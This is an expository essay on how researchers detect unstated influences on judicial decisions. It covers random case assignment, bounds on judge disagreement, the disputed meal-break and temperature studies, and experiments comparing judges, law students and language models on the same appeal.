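Courts rarely draw up their daily lists at random. A clerk may schedule quick guilty pleas first and contested hearings later, and outcomes will then change over the day even if the judge applies the same standard throughout. Critics have made this objection to a well-known study of judges' meal breaks. Comparisons between judges can fail for a similar reason. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, warn that judges' caseloads are not comparable if some judges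 sit only at certain times or specialise in certain kinds of cases.

*How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) documents this problem in Philadelphia. If eviction cases were assigned to judges at random, different judges in the same courtroom and month should have heard similar cases. Their cases instead differed so much that the probability of such a large imbalance arising by chance was about 4 in 10³⁰. The cases were still imbalanced when compared only within the same courtroom, day and hour, even though this restriction left just 40 percent of them, typically in groups of three. The most balanced comparison also matched cases on legal representation, but it covered less than a third of them and still showed some imbalance (p = 0.041).

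### What random assignment adds

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, or by a rotation that is nearly random. Each judge then receives a similar mix of cases on average, even in facts that nobody recorded. Chyn and colleagues recount an early example from New Jersey, where criminologists reported in 1932 that the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 percent of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6 percent. With random assignment and enough cases, a difference of 24 points must come from the judges.

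When two judges are compared, the two potential outcomes are the decision if judge A hears the case and the decision if judge B does. Swapping one judge for another changes the judge's politics, experience, reading of the law and attitude to risk all at once, so a difference between their decisions does not show that any particular feature of the cases caused it.

A model of bail decisions by Chyn and colleagues shows how two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree on the result. Each judge detains a defendant if the probability of misconduct before trial exceeds a threshold,

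τ = b / (a + b + c)

where *a* is the cost the judge attaches to releasing someone who then misbehaves, *b* is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and *c* is the benefit of detaining someone who would have misbehaved. A judge who gives all three the same weight has a threshold of one third. A judge who minds wrongful detention twice as much has a threshold of one half. They will disagree about every defendant whose risk lies between those two values. Both can truthfully cite flight risk, or the lack of it, and probably neither will write down a threshold.

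In other courts, judges may disagree openly. If one asylum judge states that "persecution" covers harassment by the police and another states that it does not, they will grant asylum at different rates on stated grounds. Neither a difference between judges nor the variation a regression leaves unexplained is therefore proof of an unstated ground.

Random assignment identifies the effect of whatever is assigned by chance. This is usually the judge, but occasionally it is another factor of interest. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) cites a study of whether judges' decisions depended on who had won the previous night's football game, which should be unrelated to who appears in court the next morning. Studies of outdoor temperature use similar reasoning. Defendants' race, clothes and criminal records are not randomly assigned, so this method cannot identify their effects.

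### Whether judges differ in how they treat race

Abrams and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to judges to study the influence of race indirectly. Black defendants may go to prison more often than white defendants even if no judge treats the two groups differently, because their cases differ in ways the data do not capture. But random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of cases, so if no judge treats the groups differently, the racial gap should be about the same for every judge, apart from chance. If the gap varies more than chance would explain, at least some judges are responding to race or to something associated with it.

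Abrams and colleagues tested this on 34,227 felony cases that began between 1995 and 2001 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The cases came before 70 judges. The average judge had 489 cases, only about 70 of them with white defendants, so the racial gap for a single judge has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. Chance alone would make the gaps differ quite a bit from judge to judge. To estimate how much, they simulated data in which race had the same effect on every judge's sentencing.

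The real racial gaps in imprisonment varied more from judge to judge than the simulated ones. Overall, 51 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants went to prison. The gap was 18 percentage points wider for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th, though some of that difference may be due to chance. For sentence length, the corresponding difference was 10 months, which was not distinguishable from chance. A judge's sex, age and work history did not predict the gap well, but there was somewhat better evidence that it was smaller among Black judges.

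This method cannot establish how much any judge discriminates, or against whom. If one judge has a gap of 4 points and another a gap of 22, interpreting those numbers requires knowing how large a gap the differences between the cases would produce on their own, and nobody knows that.

| Gap due to the cases themselves | Judge with a 4-point gap | Judge with a 22-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Treats both groups alike | 18 points harsher on Black defendants |
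| 13 points | 9 points harsher on white defendants | 9 points harsher on Black defendants |
| 22 points | 18 points harsher on white defendants | Treats both groups alike |

The method would not detect discrimination if all 70 judges discriminated to the same degree. Rachlinski and Wistrich (*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, 2017) therefore go too far in taking the results to suggest that many judges treat defendants of different races the same.

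The variation may also come from something other than race. Abrams and colleagues considered whether judges differ in how severely they punish drug crimes, which would produce different racial gaps if Black and white defendants faced drug charges at different rates. They found some sign of this, but the gaps also varied in cases that did not involve drugs. Any other characteristic more common in one group, such as a long criminal record, could have the same effect, and researchers cannot check characteristics missing from the data.

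### How many cases depend on the judge

Two judges' grant rates do not show how many cases they would decide differently. If each grants half of all claims, they might grant the same half or opposite halves.

Fischman worked out what the rates do imply. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of cases that judges A and B would grant, and *s* the share that both would grant. A alone would grant p − s and B alone q − s, so they would disagree in p + q − 2s of the cases. The overlap *s* cannot be larger than the smaller of *p* and *q*. It also cannot be less than zero, or less than p + q − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives

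|p − q| ≤ share decided differently ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

For judges who grant 30 and 50 percent of claims, the share lies between 20 and 80 percent.

| Per 100 claims | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Neither grants | Decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement possible | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Decisions unrelated | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 50 |
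| Least agreement possible | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The flip rate is the share of cases that would be decided differently if the judge changed, and its lower limit is the net effect of changing the judge. In the invented rerun of 1,000 bail files, the model released 56 percent of defendants when they wore suits and 54 percent when they wore tracksuits, and the flip rate was 10 percent. A researcher who knew just the two release rates could have concluded only that the flip rate was between 2 and 90 percent.

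Fischman illustrated the limits with two US Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, whose votes on the same cases are public. Between 2000 and 2009, Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ginsburg 62 percent, which implies that they disagreed in 33 to 91 percent of cases. They actually disagreed in 41 percent, which is near the lower limit but could not have been calculated from the two rates alone.

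Fischman mainly applied his method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese nationals in the New York immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the grant rate ranged from 2 to 89 percent. On average, two judges picked at random would decide at least 28.8 percent and at most 51.7 percent of cases differently. Fischman suggests that some judges may have been more inclined to believe applicants, or may have understood "well-founded fear of persecution" differently, but these limits apply whatever the reason for the disagreement.

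Disagreement among judges also implies that some decisions were wrong or that the law allowed either result. Fischman calculates that if every claim had one correct answer, judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If no decision was wrong, the law must have allowed either result in at least 84 percent of the cases.

These calculations assume that each judge would always decide the same file the same way. If judges are less consistent than that, the limits still hold for the expected rate of disagreement, but some of that disagreement would occur even if the same judge heard the case twice. Court records don't show how much, so it can't be subtracted.

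Norris narrowed the range by using a court where two judges often consider the same file in turn. In Canada's Federal Court, one judge decides whether a rejected refugee has an arguable case, and those who pass get a full hearing, often before a different judge. If two first-stage judges approve equally many claimants but one judge's approvals succeed more often at the hearing, that judge is probably better at identifying strong cases. Norris estimated that judges with equal approval rates would disagree on 13 percent of claimants. Approvals are rare in this court, so an equally strict colleague would reject 58 percent of a typical judge's approvals. Fischman's lower limit on disagreement between two such judges would be zero.

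The 13 percent figure depends on a statistical model of how judges perceive the strength of a case. A later version of *Judicial Errors* relies on weaker assumptions and also includes judges with different approval rates. It finds disagreement in at least 17 percent of appeals, two and a half times the minimum that earlier methods give.

### Several judges on one case

Appeal courts often have several judges decide a case together, which is the closest ordinary court work comes to rerunning a case. The judges have the same file, hear the same arguments and vote on the same question, so no unrecorded fact about the case can explain why their votes differ. But this comparison varies the judge rather than the case, so a split vote does not show how any one judge would have voted if the defendant had dressed differently.

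Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges*, used panels of judges to test the assumption, common in studies of randomly assigned judges, that a judge who is stricter than another overall is at least as strict in every case. BI Norwegian Business School's summary of this research, *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), reports that the assumption failed in up to 50 percent of cases in which judges disagreed. Its example is a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime.

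For the 50 percent figure, Sigstad counted a case if *any* pair of judges on the panel voted against their usual order, and a panel of five contains ten pairs. The figure therefore does not mean that the usually stricter of two judges is the more lenient one in half of their disagreements. By Sigstad's count, the assumption failed in 35 percent of cases in São Paulo's appeal court, 49 percent in Brazil's Superior Court and 42 percent in the US Supreme Court. For a single pair in São Paulo, the fourth and fifth judges to vote, the usual order was reversed in about 12 percent of their disagreements. One pair there, Judges Coelho and Castro, sat together on 59 cases, and Coelho was stricter in 14 percent of them and Castro in 3 percent.

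Such reversals are very hard to detect when each case has only one judge. *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out that most studies of randomly assigned judges therefore cannot test for them directly. Sigstad removed the case numbers from the São Paulo and Supreme Court data, so that each vote looked like a separate case, and then ran the standard indirect tests. He concluded that they were too weak to detect the reversals he had already counted.

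The votes of judges on a panel are not independent reruns of a case, because the judges influence one another. In São Paulo's three-judge appeals, a randomly chosen judge writes a preliminary opinion and votes first. Sigstad applied Fischman's method to these first votes and estimated that two judges deciding separately would disagree in at least 7 percent of cases. When they sat together, they disagreed in 0.6 percent. If the first judge was 10 percentage points stricter, the second judge was 7.6 points more likely to vote for the prosecution. The second judge's strictness had hardly any effect on the first judge's vote.

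*Dissent Aversion and Sequential Voting in the Brazilian Supreme Court* quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who explains that judges avoid dissenting because it is a bother, strains relations with colleagues, and usually has no effect on the law. A second judge who goes along with a preliminary opinion for these reasons has an unstated ground. But the opinion may instead have persuaded the second judge, who could then cite its arguments sincerely, and the votes would look the same in both cases.

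Sigstad looked for votes that were freer of this pressure. In São Paulo, two more judges vote when the first three split and the majority goes against the defendant. A judge has already dissented by then, and the fourth judge's strictness had no detectable effect on the fifth judge's vote. The 12 percent rate of reversals comes from these cases. Sigstad found no sign that the rate depended on how likely a case was to reach five judges. But the first three judges had already disagreed in all of these appeals, so two judges will probably disagree much less often in an ordinary one.

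## Two disputed findings from court records: meal breaks and outdoor temperature

Two of the best-known claims about unstated grounds come from courts where one judge decides each case. One is that parole judges become harsher as a meal break approaches, and the other is that immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days. No judge would give either factor as a reason. Critics of both findings reexamined the records and argued that the effects were much smaller than reported or did not exist.

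### Parole rulings between meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most of the prisoners were asking for parole, and the others wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

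At the start of a session, judges ruled in favour of about 65 percent of prisoners. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier course and leave things as they are. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). Almost half of the unfavourable rulings postponed the matter, on average for about a month, rather than finally refusing it.

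If the same prisoner would have been granted parole at the start of a session and refused it at the end, then the prisoner's place in the queue influenced the decision, and the judges would not have known it. Danziger and colleagues showed 16 members of the parole boards three descriptions of how case order might relate to decisions. Fifteen chose "no relation", one thought that prisoners' chances improved during a session, and nobody chose the pattern in the data.

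This interpretation requires early and late cases to be alike. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the next case, and the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The first three and last three prisoners in a session had similar numbers of previous imprisonments, and nearly all had a rehabilitation plan. The regressions adjusted for these and other facts in the case file, but not for whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

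The fall to zero also depends on how much of each session is plotted. The number of cases before a break varied from 2 to 28, so only a few long sessions have cases in the later positions. The well-known graph shows the first 95 percent of cases. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues write that the drop is about 45 points instead of 65 when only the first 80 percent are included.

### Prisoners without lawyers

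Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) summarises their evidence, which came from the original data, records they collected and interviews with court staff. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with one.

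Suppose the order of cases has no effect on any decision, but 90 percent of prisoners heard early and 30 percent of those heard late have a lawyer.

| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 315 of 900 granted | 15 of 100 granted | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |
| Late in the session | 105 of 300 granted | 105 of 700 granted | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

A researcher who did not account for whether prisoners had lawyers would find a 12-point effect of case order where none exists. But differences in representation cannot explain a fall in the approval rate from 65 percent to nearly zero. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late prisoner did, the approval rates would be 35 and 15 percent, a difference of 20 points.

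Danziger and colleagues replied that they had added legal representation to their regressions, and that case order and meal breaks still predicted the decisions in every analysis. They also denied that the order depended on the prison, although they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. In their reply, they did not report how much the effect of case order shrank after they accounted for lawyers. Chatziathanasiou rightly considers this a serious omission, because an effect can lose half its size and still pass a significance test.

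### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a similar pattern can arise even when cases come in random order and the judge never gets tired. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36 percent deserved a favourable ruling, and gave favourable and unfavourable rulings their average durations from the original study. The simulated judge had about 60 minutes per session. If the next case would run over that limit, the judge took a break and began the next session with it.

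When five minutes remain before the break, only 12 percent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. Out of 1,000 randomly ordered cases, that is about 43 of the 360 favourable cases and 294 of the 640 unfavourable ones. If the judge decides another case before the break, the chance that it is favourable is about 13 percent, rather than the 36 percent for all cases. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the favourable rate there.

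Each simulated case has a fixed outcome, so moving it to another place in the queue would never change the decision, and the flip rate is zero. The records still show a steep decline because the content of a case affects its position.

The judge needs to know only roughly how long the next case will take, not how it will end, and a thick file might be enough of a clue. Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about the next case, so Glöckner also simulated a judge who stops once time has run out. The decline then disappeared, but part of it came back, as an artificial fall of roughly 15 points, when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original graph does. Time is more likely to run out during a long case, and favourable rulings take longer, so dropping the final cases removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones.

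Glöckner estimates that planning and selective dropout could account for a fall of between 15 and 45 percentage points, but he does not claim that they explain everything. His simulated sessions began with about 45 percent favourable rulings, compared with 65 percent in the real ones. The real rate was also high in the first session of the day, when few cases could have been left over from an earlier session.

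In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the effect is so large that it should be dismissed. On a standardised scale, it is about as large as the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If hunger affected people that strongly, he writes, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45 a.m.", and nobody would schedule surgery before lunch. This is a good reason to doubt that hunger or tiredness caused the whole 65-point fall, but it has less force against a smaller effect and cannot rule out that they caused part of it.

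### New data from the same parole setting

Two of the original authors later returned to the question with two economists. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), they analysed 804 newly collected parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They again found that prisoners did worse later in a session, but the grant rate fell only from about 60 to about 30 percent. After they adjusted for the facts in the file, each later position reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

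Meier and colleagues also confirmed part of Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's objection. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. The uneven spread of lawyers would therefore add about 3 points (0.17 × 0.18) to the gap in parole rates between early and late cases. The effect of order remained when the researchers reweighted the cases to even out legal representation, and it appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

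Meier and colleagues' evidence against Glöckner's explanation is mixed. If judges put off long cases until after the break, cases should get shorter towards the end of a session. They found no such trend, but their margin of error allows for cases becoming more than two minutes shorter over ten positions, about the average difference in length between favourable and unfavourable rulings. In a better test, they left out the last case of every session, since Glöckner's mechanism works mainly through the final cases. This hardly changed the result. Leaving out the last three cases reduced the effect, but it remained sizeable.

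It is still unclear why the cases were heard in that order. Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended on when the lawyers arrived, but officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random. Random ordering would have spread lawyers roughly evenly, and the 17-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Whatever put prisoners with lawyers first may also have put stronger cases first, in ways not recorded in the file. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect. Case order therefore seems likely to have some effect, though a much smaller one than the original graph suggests. The data cannot show whether hunger, fatigue or something else causes it.

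### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou reports that the 2011 study had more than 1,400 citations by October 2021. Writers on AI and law often cite it to answer concerns that algorithms are biased. They argue that hunger leads judges to keep people in prison, so a machine could hardly do worse.

Chatziathanasiou objects that this distorts the choice, because a legislature has to weigh the risks of automated tools against the actual faults of the courts. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study, it would have taken on those risks without fixing a real problem. He also worries about trust in the courts, which depend on public support for their independence. The German far-right party AfD has cited the study in a call to put judges on a "diet" so that they give harsher sentences.

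He concludes from the evidence he discusses that there is no hungry judge effect. That is stronger than Glöckner's conclusion, and the later parole data make it harder to defend. But his objection to the policy argument doesn't depend on the effect being exactly zero, because a fault in judges does not show that a model would do better. Models don't get hungry, but in the experiment on Chinese judgments, GLM 4 gave longer sentences when the presiding judge had no savings.

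### Asylum decisions on hot days

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days. According to Roodman's *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025), they matched about 207,000 cases from 2000 to 2004 with local weather records. They compared cases in the same city and month of the year, adjusting for the judge, the applicant's nationality, other weather and air pollution. They found that the grant rate fell by 1.1 percentage points for every 10°F (5.6°C) of extra warmth, a relative drop of about 6.5 percent.

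This design looks better than the parole study's, because courts set hearing dates long before anyone can know the weather. Heyes and Saberian also found that the effect disappeared when they replaced each day's weather with that of the day before, the day after or 100 days away.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, checked the original study's public data and code and found several errors. The data matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas. The daytime temperatures covered 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. Greenwich time instead of local time. All decisions from 2001 were missing because one pollution measure was unavailable for that year. In 27 percent of the cases, applicants had withdrawn or abandoned their claims, but the analysis counted these as refusals by the judge. Spamann corrected these errors in steps and then extended the study period.

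| Data used | Change in grants per 10°F, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, 2000–2004 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Weather from the right place and time | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Better pollution data, with 2001 restored | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Only cases that a judge granted or refused | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, 1990–2019 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Temperature on the hearing date, 1990–2019 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

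The last correction matters because the original analysis used the date the judge completed the case. In 40 percent of decided cases, that date came after the hearing, and a judge who decides in writing can choose it. The final estimate has the opposite sign from the original, but it does not show that heat makes judges more generous. Spamann's preferred confidence interval, which accounts for weather being similar from one month to the next, runs from −0.01 to 0.82, so it just includes zero and clearly excludes a reduction of 1.1 points. He also found no effect of temperature on federal criminal sentences.

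Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, acknowledged errors but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Their corrected analysis left out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases. Spamann reran it with these applicants included, and the estimate went from −0.97 to −0.37, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Heyes and Saberian justified excluding Chinese applicants on the grounds that most successful Chinese claims in those years concerned forced population control, for which special rules applied. If those rules had left judges little choice, temperature could not have had much influence. But Roodman found that judges differed as much in how often they granted Chinese claims as in how often they granted others, which suggests that the rules did leave them a choice. Fischman also found a wide spread of grant rates for Chinese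 claims in New York. In the longer period from 1990 to 2019, leaving out Chinese applicants makes no difference to Spamann's estimate.

Evidence from Australia also counts against a general effect. Evans and Siminski (2020), in *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, applied similar methods to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales. They estimated that a day 10°C warmer raised the share of guilty outcomes by 0.07 percentage points, and could rule out an increase of more than 0.28 points (about 0.16 points per 10°F). However, 89 percent of the cases ended in a guilty outcome, as did 99 percent of those for drink-driving, the most common charge. The weather could hardly change such cases, so this is weaker evidence about asylum hearings than one might expect from so large a sample. Evans and Siminski also found no effect on the severity of punishment,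 where judges have more choice.

Roodman reviewed the dispute as a judge would and sided with Spamann. He also rechecked a second result from the 2019 paper, that a California agency granted parole less often on warm days between 2012 and 2015. It did not hold up in data from 2016 to 2019. The only explanation he considers viable is some form of filtering, in which researchers or journals favour analyses with striking results. He mentions two later studies that found harsher outcomes in hot weather, one in Texas and one in India. His verdict covers only the evidence in this dispute, so heat may still affect decisions in some courts.

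### How large the errors were

The original temperature estimate was almost four standard errors from zero, which would normally count as strong evidence. Corrections and extra years of data then moved it by about 1.4 points, or five standard errors. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the data were correct and the model suited them. It does not include the effect of data errors, such as assigning Texas weather to a Virginia court, or of a later decision to leave out a quarter of the applicants.

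The possible errors are much larger in the parole records. Uneven representation alone could produce a false effect of 12 points in the worked example, and Glöckner's mechanism could produce one of 15 to 45. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found by rerunning applications through models averaged 3.4 points. If researchers looked for an effect of that size in records like these without knowing what determined the order of the cases, they could easily mistake one of these errors for it.

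These two disputes are unrepresentative of research on court records, though. They attracted attention because the findings were surprising, and first estimates of surprising effects tend to be too large. Glöckner cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments and found effects averaging about half the original size.

The objections to the parole study do little to weaken research that compares judges who receive their cases at random. Differences between judges are also often large. Spamann notes that even after adjustment, grant rates among the middle half of immigration judges span more than 20 percentage points.

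Random variation alone is not enough, since the weather is as good as random and the temperature study still went wrong. Heyes and Saberian had published their data and code, so Spamann could trace most of the errors and measure how each one affected the estimate. The courts did not allow the parole researchers to share their records, so Glöckner could show what might have produced the decline, but not whether it did.

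## Randomised experiments with real judges, repeated on language models

A researcher who writes a case and randomly assigns its versions to judges does not have to account for why some cases were heard before lunch or which parties had a lawyer. But few judges agree to take part in experiments, so the samples are small. Two experiments with US federal judges are especially useful for comparison, because Posner and Saran later gave the same materials to language models.

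### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal modelled on a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The only legal question on appeal was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution accepted that, if this was required, he would have to go free.

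Each judge was randomly assigned an earlier decision of the tribunal that supported either the conviction or an acquittal. Each was also randomly assigned one of two defendants, whose descriptions appear in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* (2016). Ante Horvat, a Croat, had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his brief expressed "deep regret at all bloodshed". Borislav Vuković, a Serb, chaired the United Serbia Party and advised his government on Serb victims of Albanian persecution. The invitation described the study as being about legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, and did not mention the defendant's character.

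The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's, and the precedent had no detectable effect. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The working-paper version of *Justice Is Less Blind* (2016) reports 32 judges and a p-value below 0.01 for the difference between the defendants.

Later analyses use 31 judges and slightly different data. Three judges had voted to reverse the conviction but had written reasons for upholding it. Posner and Saran report that Spamann and Klöhn changed those votes to match the reasons. The rates in the corrected data imply the following counts.

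| Convictions upheld | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports acquittal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 9 of 16 (56%) |

The difference is now 37 points. A regression that also accounts for the precedent estimates it at 35 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 to 61, so the true effect could be modest or very large. If one more judge had upheld Horvat's conviction, the difference would have been 6 points smaller.

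Nearly all the difference comes from the 17 judges whose precedent supported conviction. Among the other 14, the two defendants fared about the same. Judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him. Neither law nor sympathy would explain that, but the groups had only six and ten judges, so it may well be chance.

The judges wrote 93 words of reasons on average, and no judge mentioned sympathy or said that the defendant's character had influenced the decision. The precedent appeared in 61 percent of the reasons, the statute in 34 percent and policy considerations in 16 percent. Sympathy was therefore an unstated ground for at least some of these judges, while the precedent had no detectable influence even though most of the reasons mentioned it.

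The precedent may still have influenced the judges. Those who received the precedent for acquittal upheld the conviction 15 percentage points more often, but the interval runs from 11 points less often to 42 points more often. The precedent could therefore have had the expected effect, making judges up to about 11 points less likely to uphold the conviction, without this experiment detecting it.

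### Remorse and other differences between the defendants

Posner and Saran point out that sympathy might be legally relevant, because a judge could take Horvat's remorse as a sign that he had lacked the guilty state of mind the crime requires. They note that no judge gave this reason, but that is weak evidence that no judge relied on it, because the experiment was meant to find out whether judges leave things out of their reasons.

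In both versions of the case, the parties agreed that the defendant knew about the crimes, and the appeal concerned only whether his help had to be specifically directed at them. In his brief, Horvat expressed regret for crimes committed by others and denied responsibility for them. His regret therefore had little bearing on his guilt.

It could have been relevant to his punishment, though. The judges had to give a verdict, and their instructions did not mention the sentence. A judge who thought 27 years too harsh for a man who had since worked for reconciliation might have seen an acquittal as the only way to help him. That would still be an unstated ground, but a different one from liking the defendant.

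The two descriptions also differ in more than remorse. Horvat and Vuković had different nationalities and supported different armed groups, which had attacked different towns. Horvat heard about some of the abuses at NATO briefings on enforcing a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, so an American judge might have seen him as an ally. The experiment estimates the effect of swapping one whole defendant for the other, and "sympathy" is a convenient label for that swap. To isolate remorse, a researcher would have to add or remove the paragraph about regret and change nothing else.

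### Students, and judges in other countries

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools and found the opposite pattern to the judges'. The students upheld 92 percent of convictions when the precedent supported conviction and 60 percent when it supported acquittal, but they upheld 77 percent whichever defendant they were given. They also read the documents differently from the judges, and 63 percent of them discussed policy. The difference between students and judges is unlikely to be due to chance, so students and other people playing judges are a poor substitute for real judges in these experiments.

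A larger version of the experiment gives some support to the finding about sympathy. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The defendant's character again affected the verdicts. An arbitrary example of a prison term in the instructions, set at 10, 25 or 40 years, also affected the sentences the judges chose. The effect of precedent was barely detectable and probably smaller than either, even though most of the judges outside the United States had some chance of receiving a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. The published version, *Judges in the Lab*, reaches the same conclusion. The larger experiment is not a fully independent replication, because 29 of the 299 judges were the American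 judges from the first one.

The larger study found hardly any effect of precedent across its seven countries together, but its Chinese results look different. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that 60 percent of the judges who received the strongest precedent for acquittal reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who received the other two precedents. Yet only 29 percent of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. They spent 13 percent of their time reading it and 4 percent reading the statute. Either precedent mattered much less in the other countries, or chance inflated the Chinese figure, which it could have done because each group had only about 16 judges.

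The likely reason for the omission is also different. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as a basis for their judgments, except for a small set of official "Guiding Cases". A Chinese judge may therefore know that a precedent was persuasive and still leave it out. An American judge who leaves out sympathy may be hiding it or may not know that it had any effect, and the written reasons look the same in all three situations.

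### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same statement of facts and the same briefs. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long, more than the model could process, so it used its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Over 100 runs, its pattern of decisions was closer to the students' than to the judges'.

| Convictions upheld | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o, 100 runs |
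|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports acquittal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |

The precedent changed GPT-4o's rate by 22 points. The sympathetic defendant did 6 points worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99 percent of its reasons and never discussed policy.

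The 25 random starting points, or "seeds", are supposed to fix the model's random choices. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment later with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. If every run were a fresh draw at the rates GPT-4o showed, about 20 would have changed on average. The seeds seem to have fixed very little, so an analyst should not treat runs with the same seed as matched pairs.

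They also tested six newer models, each at two temperatures. All but GPT-4.1 were closer to the students overall. But Llama 4 Scout treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one temperature and showed no effect at the other. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either.

Posner and Saran suggest that the newer models picked up on details about the defendant that were missing from the summaries given to GPT-4o. But by their own description, those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Differences between the models, or chance in some of the tests, seem more likely explanations.

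The way Posner and Saran framed the task also mattered. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it, and the two defendants fared about equally. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, a sympathy effect appeared (p = 0.012), though none of its reasons mentioned sympathy. Posner and Saran say this brought the model closer to the judges, but they also report that it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did. They had also tried several other prompts, which makes one low p-value weaker evidence. If the effect is real, sympathy was an unstated ground for the model's decisions, as it was for the judges' decisions on the same case file.

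GPT-4o may differ from the judges because models learn from what judges write. If judges are swayed by sympathy but leave it out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will mostly see legal reasons. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have learned this "official story" of judging. The result for Llama 4 Scout suggests that not every model follows it.

They also argue that GPT-4o cannot be the better judge, because it decided like students, and nobody thinks students would make better judges than professionals. But professionals may be better than students at most of the job and worse at ignoring a defendant's character. Neither the comparison with students nor the precedent, which the judges were free to reject, shows whether the judges or the students handled this appeal better.

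### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

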